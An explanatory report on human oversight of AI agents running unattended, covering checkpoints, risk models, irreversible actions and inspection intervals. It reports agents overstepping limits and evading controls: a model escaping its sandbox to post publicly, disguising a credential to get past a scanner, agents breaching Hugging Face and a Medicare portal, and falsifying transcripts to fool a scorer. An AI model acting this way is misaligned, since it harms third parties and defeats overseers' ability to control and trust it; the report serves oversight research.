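# Human oversight of AI agents that work unattended

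## What an unattended run is, and where people used to check it

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, that let it act on computer systems. Each use of a tool is called an action. A chatbot waits for a new message after each answer, but an agent keeps acting until it finishes the task, it gets stuck or someone stops it. Software developers were the first to use agents at scale. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all agent actions among customers of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, according to its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

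An unattended run is a stretch of agent work during which no person reads the actions or changes as they happen. Developers often speak of overnight agents, but a run that lasts through a long meeting can be just as unattended. At first, people supervised agents by staying with them. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked its user by default to approve each action before taking it. Much of the evidence on unattended runs comes from companies that sell agents and measure their own products. These companies have better data than anyone outside, but they also have an interest in showing that longer runs go well.

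### One task, from evening to morning

Suppose a developer at an online shop learns at five in the afternoon that invoices show the wrong tax on discounted orders. She tells an agent to find the cause, fix it, and leave the rest of the billing code alone. The agent reads the relevant files and replies with a plan. She corrects one step, approves the rest, and goes home.

The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. This one might hold a copy of the shop's code but no password for the live customer database. The agent searches the code, edits a file and runs the project's automatic tests, small programs that feed the code known inputs and check that the output is correct. Two tests fail, so it reads the error messages, edits again and reruns them. By midnight it may have taken a hundred actions. The whole sequence, including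 failed attempts, is called the run's trajectory. Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a code change proposed for acceptance into the project. It includes a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. At nine the developer reads the diff and either merges the change, which makes it part of the shop's code, or sends it back.

The programmer Willison describes such tools as working on a "fire-and-forget basis". Many set-ups apply this approach to a whole list of tasks. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a loop in which a short script gives the agent the next unfinished task, the agent writes the code, and tests and type checks run on the result. If they pass, the loop saves the change, marks the task as done and starts a fresh copy of the agent on the next one. Starting fresh prevents material left over from one task from confusing the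 agent on the next. Later copies get the information they need from files, which hold the history of changes, a progress log, the task list and a page of lessons learned. The loop ends when the list is empty or the script reaches a maximum number of rounds.

A schedule can replace even the evening instruction. One example in Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* is a job that runs at 2 a.m. every night, takes the top bug from the team's list, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request. Somebody wrote the prompt once, and nobody looks at the plan for any given night's run.

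### The plan, the actions and the changes

A person can check an agent's work at three points: the plan before the run, the actions during it and the changes after it.

The plan is the easiest of these to check, because the agent hasn't started work and a misunderstanding takes only a few minutes to correct. In a guide to long scientific computing runs, Anthropic advises users to spend most of their time on the instructions. In the overnight set-up described in Conveo's *Nightwatch*, a person spends the afternoon with an agent on a laptop, dividing the work into tickets and setting constraints. A second agent on a remote machine then decides the build order itself and starts other agents to carry it out.

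Someone who approves a plan and leaves has settled the goal but few of the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions in which a person took part. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only about 20% of those on how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each message from a person set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100.

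Approval of actions is the only check on those steps that comes before they take effect, and it matters most when the effect is outside the code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check stopped it. If the report had been published, someone reading the diff the next morning would not have seen that, because a diff records changed files, not the commands the agent ran. Such actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's February study, a model read a sample of nearly a million actions and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible.

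An unattended run also loses the steering that people give an agent while they watch it. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, the most common, at 32%, was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that more than half of its research staff's successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Success rates from attended work are therefore a poor guide to what the same agent would achieve alone.

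When no one approves an agent's actions as it works, people do most of their checking on the finished changes, which arrive in bulk. A developer who reads a diff ten minutes after asking for it still remembers the problem, and a wrong turn has wasted only ten minutes. After an overnight run, she may face a queue of pull requests in which later work builds on an early mistake. She cannot approve them all on the assumption that finished work is good. Cursor, another maker of coding agents, tracked pull requests from its cloud agents in June 2026 and found that between 59% and 67% were merged, depending on the length of the conversation behind them.

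Some developers hand the queue to software as well. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night when agents built 11 features of an iPhone app in 14.6 hours. For each feature, a manager agent started a new agent, approved its plan, had two other AI models review the result, and merged the change once the new agent had dealt with their findings. The reviewers found 127 problems, about 36 of which Blahunka counts as real bugs. No step in the process required a person, and the log doesn't record how many bugs the reviewers missed.

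Reading a morning report does not replace reading the changes. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a scheduled job that started coding agents at night, sent their work to a shared server and wrote a summary. One morning the summary described a quiet night but listed twelve pieces of finished work that somebody needed to upload by hand. No agent had started, because the program that the job tried to launch had moved the day before, and the job had counted untouched copies of the code as finished work. The same message had appeared twelve times two nights earlier, after real runs, and Yuvanelis had not questioned it. The fault lay in an ordinary script rather than in any agent's behavior, and that script was the only source of information about the night.

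### How common unattended runs are

Most agent work is brief. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, a period it calls a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived.

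People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks. Even if that reading is right, the finding covers only people who were present to interrupt.

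The longest turns appear to be longer in newer figures. In data from companies that used Claude Code in the spring of 2026, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* puts the median turn at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes. In 83% of those longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. These figures and Anthropic's do not form a clean trend, because the users differ and Jellyfish's turn times include the time an agent spends waiting. A long run may involve fewer decisions than its length suggests, since waiting can fill much of it. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for a build and its tests to finish, and on Blahunka's night the model was working only 26% of the time.

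The heaviest users run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, added up the running time of all the Codex turns that each person started in a day. For the median OpenAI employee, the total on 11 June 2026 was 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile it was about 71 hours, nearly 88% more than in early April. That is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock, and nobody reads everything three agents do in that time. Johnston and colleagues stress that OpenAI's own staff run agents in parallel far more than its customers do. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran two agents at the same time in the week they examined.

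These studies leave out much of the work that is most certain to be unattended. Johnston and colleagues exclude runs started by batch scripts. Anthropic limited its June study to interactive sessions and said the rest was a substantial share of activity, but gave no number. Indirect evidence suggests that the share is large. Amplifying, a site that tracks agents' public pull requests, counted about 71,000 from Claude Code on an average weekday between May and August 2026 and about 63,600 on an average weekend day, a drop of only a tenth. Hobby projects may partly explain why the drop is so small. *The Overnight Agent Pattern* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an analysis by Greptile, which sells AI code review, in which autonomous agents wrote 27.6% of merged pull requests, up from 0.86% in February 2025. That figure doesn't show whether anyone watched the agents work or read the code.

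Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, is one of the better-documented cases. Its agents work overnight on errors that an evaluation suite has found in the driving software. They study the cases the software missed, draft a proposal, run experiments and try again. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes the engineer Kai Zhou on an agent that he started at 10 p.m. and that ran until 5 a.m., leaving three pull requests. The work is suited to running unattended because each attempt gets a score, so the agent can tell whether it is improving without asking anyone. The account comes from a customer story on Anthropic's website and describes one successful night that the engineer chose to mention.

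### Three kinds of absence

"Unattended" can mean that nobody approves the actions, that nobody reads the changes, or that nobody is reachable. Any of these can occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

An agent can act without approval while its user is present. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and since August 2026 an automatic reviewer has replaced the user by default on most plans. Vorwerck reports that Zhou usually has three or four such sessions open during the day and checks them when he needs to. He approves almost nothing but can stop any session within seconds.

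A developer can approve every command and still merge the result without looking at it. Amplifying sampled 120 merged pull requests from Cursor's agents in August 2026 and found that a human other than the author had reviewed 35.8% of them. In projects that belonged to a company or had some public following, the share was 77.8%. The count excludes anyone who read a diff and merged it without leaving a review, so the share of changes that somebody read is probably higher.

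Someone needs to be reachable when a run raises a question that the agent cannot or should not settle alone. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani uses "management by exception" for set-ups in which a person steps in only when something fails. These set-ups depend on someone answering. Before Anthropic released its automatic reviewer, Zhou had begun to build one that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to colleagues over Slack. That safeguard works during office hours, but at three in the morning the message goes unread, and the run must either wait or go ahead without an answer. Anthropic's documentation for scheduled runs has described both arrangements. An earlier version ruled out approval prompts during a run, while the current one refers to runs that stop and wait for the user.

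Nuro's overnight agents work without a person's approval while the engineers are off duty, but they leave their pull requests for review in the morning. In Blahunka's overnight run, the manager agent merged each finished feature before starting the next.

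## Why risk grows with the length of a run

An agent that works through the night may take hundreds or thousands of actions that nobody reads at the time. The simplest way to combine their risks is to assume that each action does harm with the same small probability p, whatever happened before it. Each action is then harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n actions in a run are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

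Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. A run of 100 actions, roughly the size of the tax repair at the online shop, has a 1% chance of doing harm. The chance rises to about 10% for 1,000 actions and 63% for 10,000. While the chance is small, doubling the length of a run roughly doubles it.

Operators rarely know p, the chance that a single action causes harm, and a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. An agent with a p of 3 in 1,000 would still get through 1,000 actions without harm about one time in 20, so a developer who has seen 1,000 harmless actions can rule out an agent that bad with only about 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that p is no higher than 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 actions without harm, and somebody would have to check them all.

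The formula depends only on the total number of actions, so it assigns the same risk to one run of 10,000 actions as to a hundred separate runs of 100. If long runs are riskier per action than short ones, the risk of each action must change as the run goes on.

### The half-life model

Ord (2025) applied the same reasoning to a different event, failure to complete a task, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time. This length measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons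 of Frontier AI Models*.

Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. High reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by ten. Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can cause the whole task to fail, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

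A constant hazard predicts 80% horizons about three times shorter than the 50% ones, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found them four to six times shorter. An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Hamilton fitted a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is lower. His estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

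The difference matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the two versions give these task lengths:

| Success rate needed | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

On an 80-hour task, the falling hazard gives a 35% chance of success instead of 25%. Ord warns that a third curve, which METR uses, fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99% horizon 20 times higher. He concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

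Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the published curves are compatible with a hazard that falls within each task, stays constant or even rises. The curves therefore can't establish that an agent that has survived the first few hours of an overnight run will be safer in the next few. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard and half are easy, and that each has its own constant hazard. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, and the remaining successes come from the easy ones. The average curve flattens even though no single task becomes safer as the agent works on it. METR's results contain such a mixture. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

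The horizons have grown enormously since Ord first wrote. METR published new estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time.

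A task's difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. The chance of failure per human minute therefore can't be constant over that range.

Agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. With a constant hazard, such agents would have an 80% horizon of between 35 and 70 minutes. The ratios in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put OpenAI's actual figure at about 12 minutes. One likely reason for the gap is again a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Udinmwen gives a success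 rate of 79% for checks on training runs, but agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. The kind of work seems to matter at least as much as its length, so a developer can't reliably predict an agent's chances from the length of a task alone.

Failing a task is also different from doing harm. A failed run may only produce a pull request that nobody merges, while a successful run may leak a password. The half-life model therefore doesn't give a value for p, but it can be used to examine whether the risk per step stays the same over a long run.

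### When one action affects the next

Zhao tested whether models make more mistakes on the same steps when the task is longer. Each task was a chain of small calculations, each using the result of the one before. Some tasks had 24 steps and others had 48, with the same first 24. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a repeat with new problems, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% in the short task and 13.4% in the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop. When Zhao doubled a 48-step task, the share of runs with the first 48 steps correct fell by 31.5 percentage points.

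Much of the effect came from longer input, although the longer lists of numbers added only 144 tokens, or word fragments, to Qwen's prompt. Accuracy also dropped, though by less, when no calculation depended on an earlier one. On at least some problems, errors built up faster in the second half of a run than in the first, the opposite of what Ord had inferred from METR's curves. When Zhao supplied the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be different for agents. But the experiment shows that the same step can become harder just because it is part of a longer job.

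Later work can also build on an early error. An agent that mistakes the live customer database for a test copy will keep acting on that belief, which makes each later action more dangerous. Suppose an agent makes an unnoticed mistake of this sort about once in 1,000 actions, and the mistake raises the chance that each later action causes harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Ten separate runs of 100 actions would then cause an average of 0.14 harms in total. A single run of 1,000 actions would cause an average of 0.43, about three times as many, because more actions would follow a mistake.

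Short runs have this advantage only if each starts without errors from earlier runs. Each fresh copy of the agent in Osmani's loop reads the same progress log and page of lessons learned, so a false entry in either can mislead every later copy. In Blahunka's overnight example, later features could inherit bugs that the reviewers had missed in earlier ones. Zhao's restart from step 24 worked because somebody already knew the correct value, but an overnight run seldom has anyone available to supply one.

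OpenAI's models were also worse at remembering instructions over long runs, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which doesn't explain why. A plausible cause is that a model works from the text of its session, and by midnight an instruction typed at five in the afternoon is a tiny part of that text, which is mostly code and error messages. The agent is probably more likely to forget limits than goals, because failing tests keep reminding it that the tax calculation is wrong, but nothing reminds it to leave the rest of the billing code alone. OpenAI says that after it trained its model specifically to retain instructions, the model stayed within its limits through longer runs.

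The risk also rises when an agent gets stuck. It will usually try the obvious routes first, and these tend to be the ones its user had in mind. If those fail, the remaining routes are more likely to involve something the user would have refused. An agent that stops at the first obstacle never tries them. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

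### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had designed that internal model to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, saw behavior that had not appeared in its tests, and paused the model's use.

In one case, a model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, found a better way to adjust the training as it progressed. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask for a pull request on the public site GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and opened the pull request. The model should not have let a general instruction it found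 during the task override an explicit limit set by the person in charge. Long runs make such conflicts more likely because the agent reads more documents, many of which contain their own instructions.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behavior because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models had also attempted the speedrun but gave up on the pull request when the sandbox blocked it. If a behavior appears only after an hour of failed attempts, repeating a ten-minute test will never reveal it. Even a behavior that could appear at any time is hard to catch in short tests. If it occurs once in 10,000 actions, a test of 100 actions has about a 1% chance of revealing it. OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as real runs, and built new ones from the incidents it had seen.

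In another case, acceptable steps added up to an unacceptable result. OpenAI had asked the model to solve a problem, and the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

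Most steps in such a sequence look ordinary. An agent edits scripts and runs them all night, and a reviewer who saw any one step alone would have little reason to object. The reviewer can see the purpose only by reading the steps together, along with the instruction they violate. Approving each action separately is therefore not the same as approving the result. OpenAI's remedies included a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can pause a session.

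Two milder cases from OpenAI's tests of its new safeguards show what a stuck agent may do without planning to evade a control. In one, every command was hanging, and the model tried to kill all the processes it had permission to kill, but its command timed out before taking effect. In the other, a resource had disappeared, and the model searched for it on other machines, including some that belonged to other employees, which it failed to enter. A far more serious case became public a day after this account. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

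OpenAI describes a handful of incidents but doesn't give the total number of runs, so outsiders can't estimate p from its account. The incidents do show that a model can do these things in ordinary use, without an attacker trying to mislead it.

### Actions that can't be undone

OpenAI closed the GitHub pull request quickly, but other people in the contest had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the speedrun. Opus had found the pull request and used its method. Closing the request undid the action, but its effects had already spread into other people's work. In this case the model had revealed only a training technique. If it had posted customer records, closing the page just as quickly would not have undone the disclosure.

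An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with reasonable effort and expense. This depends as much on the circumstances as on the action. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup. The developer at the online shop can withdraw a faulty tax calculation in a minute, but she can't recall the invoices it has already produced. A mistake can therefore become irreversible before anyone notices it, so the size of the loss depends partly on the detection delay, which is the time before a responsible person learns of a harmful action.

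Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up over a long run. Anthropic classed 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. If that share applied evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action, and a run of 1,000 would include about eight.

A few irreversible actions can account for most of the expected loss, which is the chance of each mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause, added up over the run. Suppose that a run of 1,000 actions includes eight irreversible ones and that the agent gets 1% of each kind wrong. It will make about ten reversible mistakes, and if each takes 15 minutes to put right, the expected loss from them is two and a half hours. The expected number of irreversible mistakes is 0.08, but if each takes 200 hours of work to deal with, the expected loss is 16 hours. The irreversible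 actions are less than 1% of the run but account for 87% of its expected loss. At equal error rates, they account for more than half whenever an irreversible mistake does more than 124 times as much harm as a reversible one, which a leaked customer database could easily do.

The 0.8% is an average over very different agents. An agent that answers customers' emails takes an irreversible action with every reply, while one that edits code in a sandbox may never take one. The Claude model that classified the actions often didn't have enough information to distinguish real actions from tests. It also classified each action separately, so it could not have detected a harmful sequence of reversible steps.

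Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 73% of the sampled actions, so the sample mostly describes attended work. Involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where runs are likely to be longer.

### How far better models reduce the risk

The calculations so far hold p fixed, but p differs between models and has probably been falling for ordinary mistakes. In Hamilton's fits, k hardly changed between model generations, and newer models improved because their hazard was lower at every point in a task. At Anthropic, the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers' agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. An overnight run with a current model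 may well be safer than a much shorter one with a model from 2025.

However, people tend to give more reliable agents longer jobs. If p, the chance that a single action causes harm, falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 and the typical run grows from 1,000 actions to 2,000, the chance of harm during a run stays at about 10%. Runs become safer only if p falls faster than their length grows.

Greater ability can also raise the risk of some harms. The earlier models in the speedrun stayed in the sandbox because they were not persistent or skilled enough to get out. The new model was better at both the contest and escaping. Its behavior improved after OpenAI changed its training and safeguards. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI said those they missed were all of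 low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards in the several weeks before it published its account.

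## How long mistakes go unnoticed, and how often to look

A mistake that does $300 of damage an hour costs $300 if someone finds it after an hour, and about $50,000 if it runs for a week. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they do little to shorten how long each one continues. That depends on who is looking, how often, and whether the people who see a warning can stop the run.

### The Hugging Face incident

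The best-documented delay occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software weaknesses, and had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do such things, but a more useful record of how people handled the warnings.

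The agents were supposed to work separately and without free access to the internet, and they got past both restrictions. OpenAI reconstructed the dates in its technical report:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first unauthorized message, asking other agents for a missing file | |
| Late May | Reached the internet and kept exchanging messages | One team noticed both |
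| 27 June | Caused unusual traffic on the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Evaluations resumed on the rebuilt service |
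| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security alert led staff to stop the evaluation |

The decisive alert came 68 days after the first message and just over 8 days after the first theft of Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted well before OpenAI noticed.

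The people who saw the early signs either did not see their importance or did not tell those who could have acted. The team that saw the messages in May was not the group that handled the outage in July. The on-call responders also found the message board on 27 June, when they advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents could mean. OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The responders treated the outage as a familiar kind of incident, a failed service with a compromised administrator account. They revoked credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC the agents were on the internet again.

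Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June decision among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have" done so.

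OpenAI already used AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. An extra day would have been valuable because, once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

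The estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and the alert two weeks before the breach had not led anyone to do so. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

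The decisive alert went off at 12:03 on 19 July, but responders didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

### Incidents found months later

Eight days is short compared with most of OpenAI's other cases. By 16 October 2026 the company had disclosed 19 incidents of agents misbehaving (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment on 26 June, which OpenAI learned of in September. OpenAI disclosed the most recent case, from 6 October, within ten days. It says that it now monitors all its training and evaluation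 runs, which may explain the difference, though one case is too few to tell.

Some delays were even longer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that uploaded files to public hosting services in October and January without asking the user. OpenAI published the case only in mid-September, with a voluntary framework for reporting such behavior. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the previous six months. If that includes the October upload, at least four months passed before anyone noticed it.

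The dates are most complete for an incident in Australia. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past runs. It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's security team found it about 36 hours later during a daily sweep. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

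That confirmation came 88 days after the access, and 83 of those days had passed before OpenAI sent its email. Checking the inbox every hour would have saved a day and a half at most. Reading the agent's log in June would have saved the most time, followed by telling the agency as soon as someone had read the log.

The seriousness of the access remains in dispute. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) found that archived code on the site had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to break in. At that point neither side had released the agent's logs, which could have settled the matter. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence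 of access to patient records. If that is right, the harm was fairly small, but the very long delay increased it.

Outsiders sometimes find traces of agents before the operator discloses them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, needed only days to trace OpenAI's agents to 55 websites they had visited between March and 20 September. Most of the data the agents collected there was public.

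These cases can't establish a typical delay. Incidents that nobody has found yet can't be counted, so the longest delays are the least likely to appear. Many of the discoveries date from August and September because OpenAI searched its old logs after the Hugging Face breach. The delays therefore partly reflect when the company began to look, rather than how well the agents had hidden what they did.

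### Could routine monitoring have caught them?

METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that anyone who reads the logs can see most misbehavior by agents. It lists 44 cases, compiled before the Hugging Face breach, in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if companies applied it.

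The conclusion is sound for these cases but hard to extend to others. METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received two from companies anonymously. An agent that did erase its traces would probably not appear in such a collection, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe incidents.

The Hugging Face agents came closer to making the logs unreliable. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behavior. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if a different command had run (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The falsifications were small, and the agents' reasoning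 showed that they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different copies of the record. Either way, a monitor is safer if it reads a log the agent cannot change.

Most of the agents' reasoning was nonetheless explicit. Some wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and then continued. Nobody was reading the logs at the time, so the clearest evidence of the breach went unnoticed for days.

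Searching those logs afterwards is a large job. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. Assuming an AI model could check each run for one cent, checking a billion would cost $10 million. People can practically read far fewer. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, received over a thousand transcripts and still relied on AI models to analyze them. The 19 published incidents are a tiny fraction of billions of runs, so almost everything a reviewer reads will be harmless. An operator therefore has to decide how much review is worth the money and time.

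### The best interval between inspections

Suppose that someone inspects an agent's work every T hours, at a cost of c each time. The inspections cost c/T per hour. Failures arrive at a rate of h per hour, and each does d dollars of damage per hour until an inspection finds it. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two inspections, so on average it lasts T/2 hours. The failures therefore cost hdT/2 per hour, and the total is

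C(T) = c/T + hdT/2

More frequent inspections raise the first term and lower the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + hd/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c/(hd))

Suppose an inspection costs $60, a failure occurs once in 100 hours on average (h = 0.01), and an undetected failure does $300 of damage an hour. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour would have that failure rate if each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The best interval between inspections is then √40, or about 6.3 hours. At that interval, inspections and damage each cost about $9.50 an hour, for a total of about $19. These two costs are always equal at the best interval, so a team that spends far more on inspections than it loses to undetected failures is inspecting too often.

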